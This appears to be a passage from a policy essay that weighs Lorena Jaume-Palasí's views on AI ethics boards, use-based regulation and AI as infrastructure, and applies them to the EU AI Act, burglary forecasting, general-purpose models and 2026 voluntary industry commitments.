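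Exposing ethics-washing is also not enough. Harcourt (2026) argues in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticism of AI can itself obscure people's own responsibility for the values these systems embody. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp would presumably agree, since they spread responsibility widely.

### The board she joined

Jaume-Palasí has sat on an ethics board herself. Cyber Valley (2019) announced her appointment to its Public Advisory Board on 27 August. The other members included professors of ethics and technology assessment, a start-up founder, a journalist and an organiser of the Fridays for Future climate protests.

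The board's members can read every application to the research fund, which had 5 million euros for four years, and they attend the meetings of the committee that awards the money. That committee, which has an academic majority, judges proposals by their scientific excellence. Under the published procedure, an ethical objection therefore has no formal weight, even if an excellent proposal would be socially harmful. The board also does not review what partner companies such as Amazon, BMW and Bosch do in their own laboratories.

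Her seat on the board is consistent with her views. She objects to rules that ignore context, and a board that reads actual proposals can at least ask what each project is for. Cyber Valley (2019) reports that at its second meeting, on 13 November 2019, the board recommended that scientists consider possible applications and social effects early in their research. By her own argument, review at this stage is limited, because the risks depend on where the research is used, and a reviewer of basic research cannot yet see that. Somebody would have to review it again when a hospital or a police force wants to use the result.

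Her argument seems to allow for a board that examines particular uses, considers effects on groups and neighbourhoods as well as individuals, and reports to a public authority that can reject those uses. She has not published such a design. The power to reject matters most, because even a body that asks for advice may ignore it. For example, the EU expert group proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, and Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* complains that the Commission disregarded the idea.

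### The White House commitments of 2026

All three complaints can be tested on a current case, although the application is not Jaume-Palasí's. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

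These promises are more specific than most AI ethics guidelines. In January it should be easy to check whether each company has an auditor. The audits will be harder to judge, because the companies hire the auditors and the auditors are due before the standards. The accord has a better mandate than Google's council had, because an elected president is party to it, but no legislature voted on it. It is too early to tell whether Congress will build on the commitments or treat them as a reason to wait. Jaume-Palasí's approach would also raise a question about scope, since an audit of a developer's internal controls may reveal very little about how a bank or a police force uses the model.

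## Law, public institutions and rules for particular uses

Jaume-Palasí would apply different rules to similar software depending on whether a bank, a police force or a music service uses it. In 2017, she and Spielkamp proposed a taxonomy to help work out which rules fit which use. It first separates systems that shape the life of a collective from those that deal with individuals. They thought regulators were wrong to start with whether a system processes personal data and only then consider the field, such as health or transport.

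### The 2017 taxonomy

Systems that shape collective life count as social goods. Social goods include the societal frame, meaning the structures through which people access public life, such as streets and search engines. They also include collective goods such as knowledge, which everyone should be able to use and help shape. Individual goods are services that people choose for themselves or that others use on them.

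| Category | Example | Who controls it | Fitting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal frame | Search engine, social network, town streets | A small, identifiable group | Strict accountability for public operators, and perhaps special duties for private ones |
| Collective goods | Knowledge, open-source software | The community | Open access for all, with a shared duty to keep the good going |
| Services people choose | Fitness tracker, game, music app | The user, to some extent | Consent |
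| Services others use on them | Credit score, support for a visa decision | The bank or authority | Review of a company's standard terms, and specific legal rules for companies and the state |

The duties for individual goods largely describe existing law. Those for privately run frames are more of a suggestion, which Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp support by pointing to broadcasting. Broadcasters influence public opinion, so the law gives them special privileges and obligations. Digital platforms now have a similar influence, but they are neither press nor state.

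Someone who dislikes a music app can delete it, but a loan applicant cannot opt out of the bank's scoring system and may not know it exists. This difference in people's ability to refuse is a good reason to treat the two systems differently, even if they use the same algorithm.

The scheme works less well when a service that one person chooses affects other people. It leaves fitness trackers to individual consent, yet the Strava map exposed military bases, and one soldier's consent could not have protected the others. A regulator would have to classify each use of the data, including publishing the map, instead of classifying the app once.

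Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp wanted the taxonomy to fit the distinction between public and civil law. In public law, fundamental rights directly limit what the state may do to citizens, so a city that bans a demonstration must justify restricting its citizens' freedom. Civil law governs dealings between private parties, who all have rights, so a court has to weigh one party's rights against another's. For example, when a social network deletes a post, the user's freedom of speech competes with the company's freedom to run its business.

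A large platform can affect public debate more than a town council can, so it would be a mistake to treat it as just another private party. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 imposes special duties close to those they had in mind. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. These duties apply because of a platform's size and role, whatever kind of algorithm it uses.

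### AI as immaterial infrastructure

Jaume-Palasí later extended the idea of infrastructure from platforms to AI in general. "It is not a product; it is immaterial infrastructure," she writes in Revista IDEES. She distinguishes it from hard infrastructure, such as roads and cables, and from soft infrastructure, meaning the institutions that maintain a country's health, education, culture and economy. To automate a process, an organisation standardises the steps and expresses them mathematically. A layer of software then permanently mediates between the people involved. On social media, this layer determines when and in what format people can talk to each other.

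Jaume-Palasí compares AI with older infrastructure feature by feature. AI code changes constantly, unlike roads, but she argues that the layer of standards it creates is stable. Infrastructure also depends on other infrastructure, as AI depends on electricity and cables. A household or company usually cannot provide infrastructure alone. A family can bake its own bread, but even with solar panels it still needs the grid for a secure electricity supply.

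This last comparison fits a dominant social network better than it fits AI as a whole. A company can download a capable model and run it on its own machines, which is closer to baking bread. But a benefits claimant cannot choose another benefits office, however cheap the office's software was. In that case, the public service is the infrastructure, and AI matters because the service is now delivered through it.

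Physical infrastructure can also exclude people without anyone intending it. Jaume-Palasí gives the example of a tunnel too low for buses, which shuts out people who cannot afford a car. She compares it to an automatic soap dispenser that fails to detect darker skin because its developers and testers had lighter skin. In both cases, somebody set a technical standard with only some users in mind.

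She assesses such effects using the eight spatial planning criteria that she and Peralta proposed: diversity; access to public services; sustainability; social cohesion; a balance of social, economic, ecological and cultural conditions, including between regions; a balanced and varied economic structure; the preservation and development of cultures; and the needs of defence and civil protection.

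Suppose a benefits office closes its counters and moves all applications to an automated system. An auditor could find that the system calculates every payment correctly and treats all ethnic groups equally. The planning criteria would also raise useful questions that an audit of the algorithm alone could miss, such as what happens during an outage and whether people in villages with poor internet can still apply.

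But the criteria do not rank these aims, which can conflict. For example, more surveillance may help civil protection but harm social cohesion. Jaume-Palasí points out that an AI system optimises for a chosen goal at the expense of others. She sees choosing that goal as a political decision and is wary of leaving it to experts. In her history of planning, technical experts in the 1930s believed that efficient, rational infrastructure could take subjectivity out of politics. By the 1970s, public debate and participation were challenging the supposed neutrality of such projects.

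Speaking to CIDOB during the pandemic, Jaume-Palasí warned that digital infrastructure built in an emergency outlasts it, just as a motorway would. Crises also widen inequalities, and she thought systems built during them would carry that greater inequality forward. It is therefore risky to put off democratic debate until a system is running.

This is a good case for public decisions, but she doesn't propose a particular authority, permit or voting procedure in either the interview or the article. One possible model is the EU's rules on environmental impact assessment, under which authorities must consult the public before approving a motorway. A city could do the same before automating access to housing or benefits, and residents could then challenge the decision in court.

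Jaume-Palasí says only a few areas of law, such as labour law, can deal with discrimination as a collective problem. German works councils are one example, though not one she gives. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and no employee has to prove personal harm first. Residents have no comparable general right when police or a housing office automates a process. Jaume-Palasí thinks this gap will matter more as AI spreads through health care, energy and welfare. She asks democracies to develop legal tools for the public interest but does not draft any.

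### Testing her view on the EU AI Act

No text or quotation has been found in which Jaume-Palasí comments on the EU AI Act, so this report's application of her arguments to the Act is not her own. The closest evidence is from 2021, when CIDOB asked her about the EU's digital proposals. She said Europe was regulating data processing, the governance of algorithms, hardware and firmware more horizontally, meaning across sectors, with a view to laws for each field. She did not say whether she approved.

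She said in the same answer that lawmakers in the legal tradition most common in Europe have to establish in advance which value a law will protect. This helps explain the appeal of regulating particular uses of AI. A law on lending can protect fair access to credit, and a law on policing can protect freedom of movement. A law on AI as such has to protect many values at once, and lawmakers may find it harder to say which should prevail.

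The EU AI Act does largely regulate by use. It bans some practices and lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. An employer who uses an AI model to rank job applicants has legal duties that a person asking the same model for a recipe does not have. AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, can also count as high-risk.

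The Act turned much of the expert group's list into binding requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must arrange for human oversight, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But societal and environmental well-being, which the group added late, has no direct counterpart among these requirements, and the Act leaves environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes of conduct. The part of the guidelines closest to Jaume-Palasí's concern for society therefore has some of the weakest legal backing.

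The Act's legal form also fits poorly with her idea of infrastructure. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch told Democracy Technologies that the Act is a product safety law, and that AI systems will carry the same CE marks as child car seats and hair dryers. A safe hair dryer is safe in almost any bathroom, but a motorway's effects depend on where it is built, because it can connect one district and cut another in half. Product rules can make a system more reliable, but they cannot determine whether a city should use it.

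The Act goes beyond product safety by requiring public bodies, and some private ones such as lenders that score customers, to assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before using it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected as well as the individuals. This brings the law closer to Jaume-Palasí's position, although the Act does not require a public hearing and frames the assessment around rights.

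### Burglary forecasts under the Act

The Act does not close the gap that Jaume-Palasí found in the regulation of burglary forecasts. Its ban on crime prediction covers only forecasts about individuals that are based solely on profiling or personality traits, so it does not cover software that flags a few streets. The ban could still apply if the police used such a system to give residents individual risk scores.

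The high-risk rules probably do not apply either. Their list for law enforcement covers assessments of people, lie detectors and the evaluation of evidence, but not forecasts of places. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a broader ban that mentioned groups as well as individuals. Negotiators later removed the reference to groups, and even the broader ban might not have covered a forecast based on anonymous burglary records.

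Some policing software may not count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, contrasts these with software that follows fixed rules. A program that flags an area whenever a burglary meets criteria chosen by analysts could therefore fall outside the definition, while a machine-learning system might produce the same map and lead to the same patrols. The case for technology-neutral rules is most convincing here, because it makes little sense for residents' protection to depend on which program the police bought.

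### General-purpose models and the timetable

The Act departs from regulation by use in its chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and tampering. The law presumes that a model could pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

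Jaume-Palasí's objection to technology-based rules clearly applies to this computing threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of computing, so the threshold will become a worse guide to what a model can do. The Commission can change it and can also designate models on other grounds, including how many business users they have. If the concern is infrastructure, a model's number of users is a better criterion than the amount of computing.

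Yet the same chapter comes closest to her idea of collective harm, because its definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "society as a whole" that can spread at scale. A regulator can therefore consider some harms to society without first finding an individual victim. Her concern for collective effects is thus a reason to support the chapter, even though she objects to regulating the technology.

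Unlike the guidelines, the Act has penalties. GZERO Media's *How to govern the unknown* reports fines of up to 7% of annual global revenue. That maximum applies to banned practices. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of them in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Commission's 2025 proposal |
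|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | No delay |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No delay |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

The proposed dates apply only if Parliament and the member states adopted them, and no confirmation has been found. The duties for hiring and credit scoring may therefore already be in force. A long delay would weaken the argument that law protects people better than voluntary promises, at least for people whom companies score before the duties take effect.

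Law also needs authorities to enforce it. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name theirs for the AI Act, and Germany missed the deadline. Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* attributes this to the early end of the governing coalition in late 2024. Relying on public institutions, as Jaume-Palasí prefers, depends on states setting them up on time and giving them competent staff.

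### Gaps between sectors

Rules for particular uses can leave gaps, because nobody can list every use in advance. Such rules did not cover the burglary forecasts, for example. A general AI law seems the natural way to fill these gaps. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper defending the EU's approach, lists legal certainty among the benefits of such a law.

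But the AI Act is general and still misses the forecasts. Its overlap with other rules also confuses companies. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based on interviews, finds particular difficulties where the Act overlaps with the rules on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small and medium-sized companies often struggle to work out which rules apply to them.

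A better remedy would be a general duty attached to a function. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making places such a duty on federal departments. Before using an automated system to make or support administrative decisions, a department must assess the system's impact, including on the rights and well-being of communities. The directive covers simple rule-based systems too, but not private companies, and an administrative decision about a person is different from a patrol plan. Still, lawmakers could extend this method to policing without naming a technology.

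### One model with many uses

General-purpose models pose a harder problem for Jaume-Palasí's approach. If a hospital, a bank and a school all build on the same model, a flaw in it could affect all three. Each could test its own application but could not inspect how the developer trained the model. Rules that apply only to the final use would leave the organisations that know least about the model to find the flaw.

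The Act partly addresses this problem. A bank that turns a general chatbot into a credit-scoring system takes on the legal duties of a provider of high-risk AI, because it has changed the system's purpose. It is fair to hold the bank responsible for that choice, but the rule does not give the bank access to the training process, so the model's developer still needs to have duties too.

Jaume-Palasí can accept duties for developers, since she and Spielkamp assign responsibility to everyone who can influence or control a system. Electricity, like AI, has many uses, and governments regulate both the grid and the safety of individual appliances. The infrastructure argument therefore supports rules for the most widely used models, alongside rules for lending, medicine and policing. It would be hard to reconcile with a strict view that only uses should be regulated.

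### Infrastructure in every sector

Jaume-Palasí's later claim that AI is infrastructure in every sector is hard to reconcile with her insistence on context. In Revista IDEES, she applies the claim to health, agriculture, banking, e-commerce and other fields, and offers one set of criteria for all of them. Those criteria form a general framework for AI, although she criticises others for starting from general principles.

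The 2017 paper was more selective. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp considered the objection that personalised services should also count as social goods because they sort people into groups. They rejected it because services for individuals follow a different logic from those directed at the common good. In her later article, Jaume-Palasí uses the same fact about grouping to argue that AI is a collective technology. She has in effect moved towards the objection she once rejected, without explaining what remains of the category of individual goods.

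Planning law offers a way to keep most of both positions. The same broad principles apply to every road, but an authority still decides on each route, and minor acts such as painting a bicycle need no planning permission. Applied to AI, this would mean setting general criteria for systems that many people depend on and cannot easily refuse, then deciding on each use separately. A game or a bakery's flour forecast would not need this review. On this reading, whether the rules apply depends on the system's role in people's lives more than on whether it contains AI.

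The claim that AI *can become* infrastructure is enough for this purpose and easier to defend than the claim that it always is. Researchers are still working out what should follow from the idea. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, lists a €1.26 million project that examines AI as a distinct form of infrastructure and runs from February 2026 to January 2029. Its planned results include design requirements and recommendations for regulators, practical details that Jaume-Palasí's account lacks.
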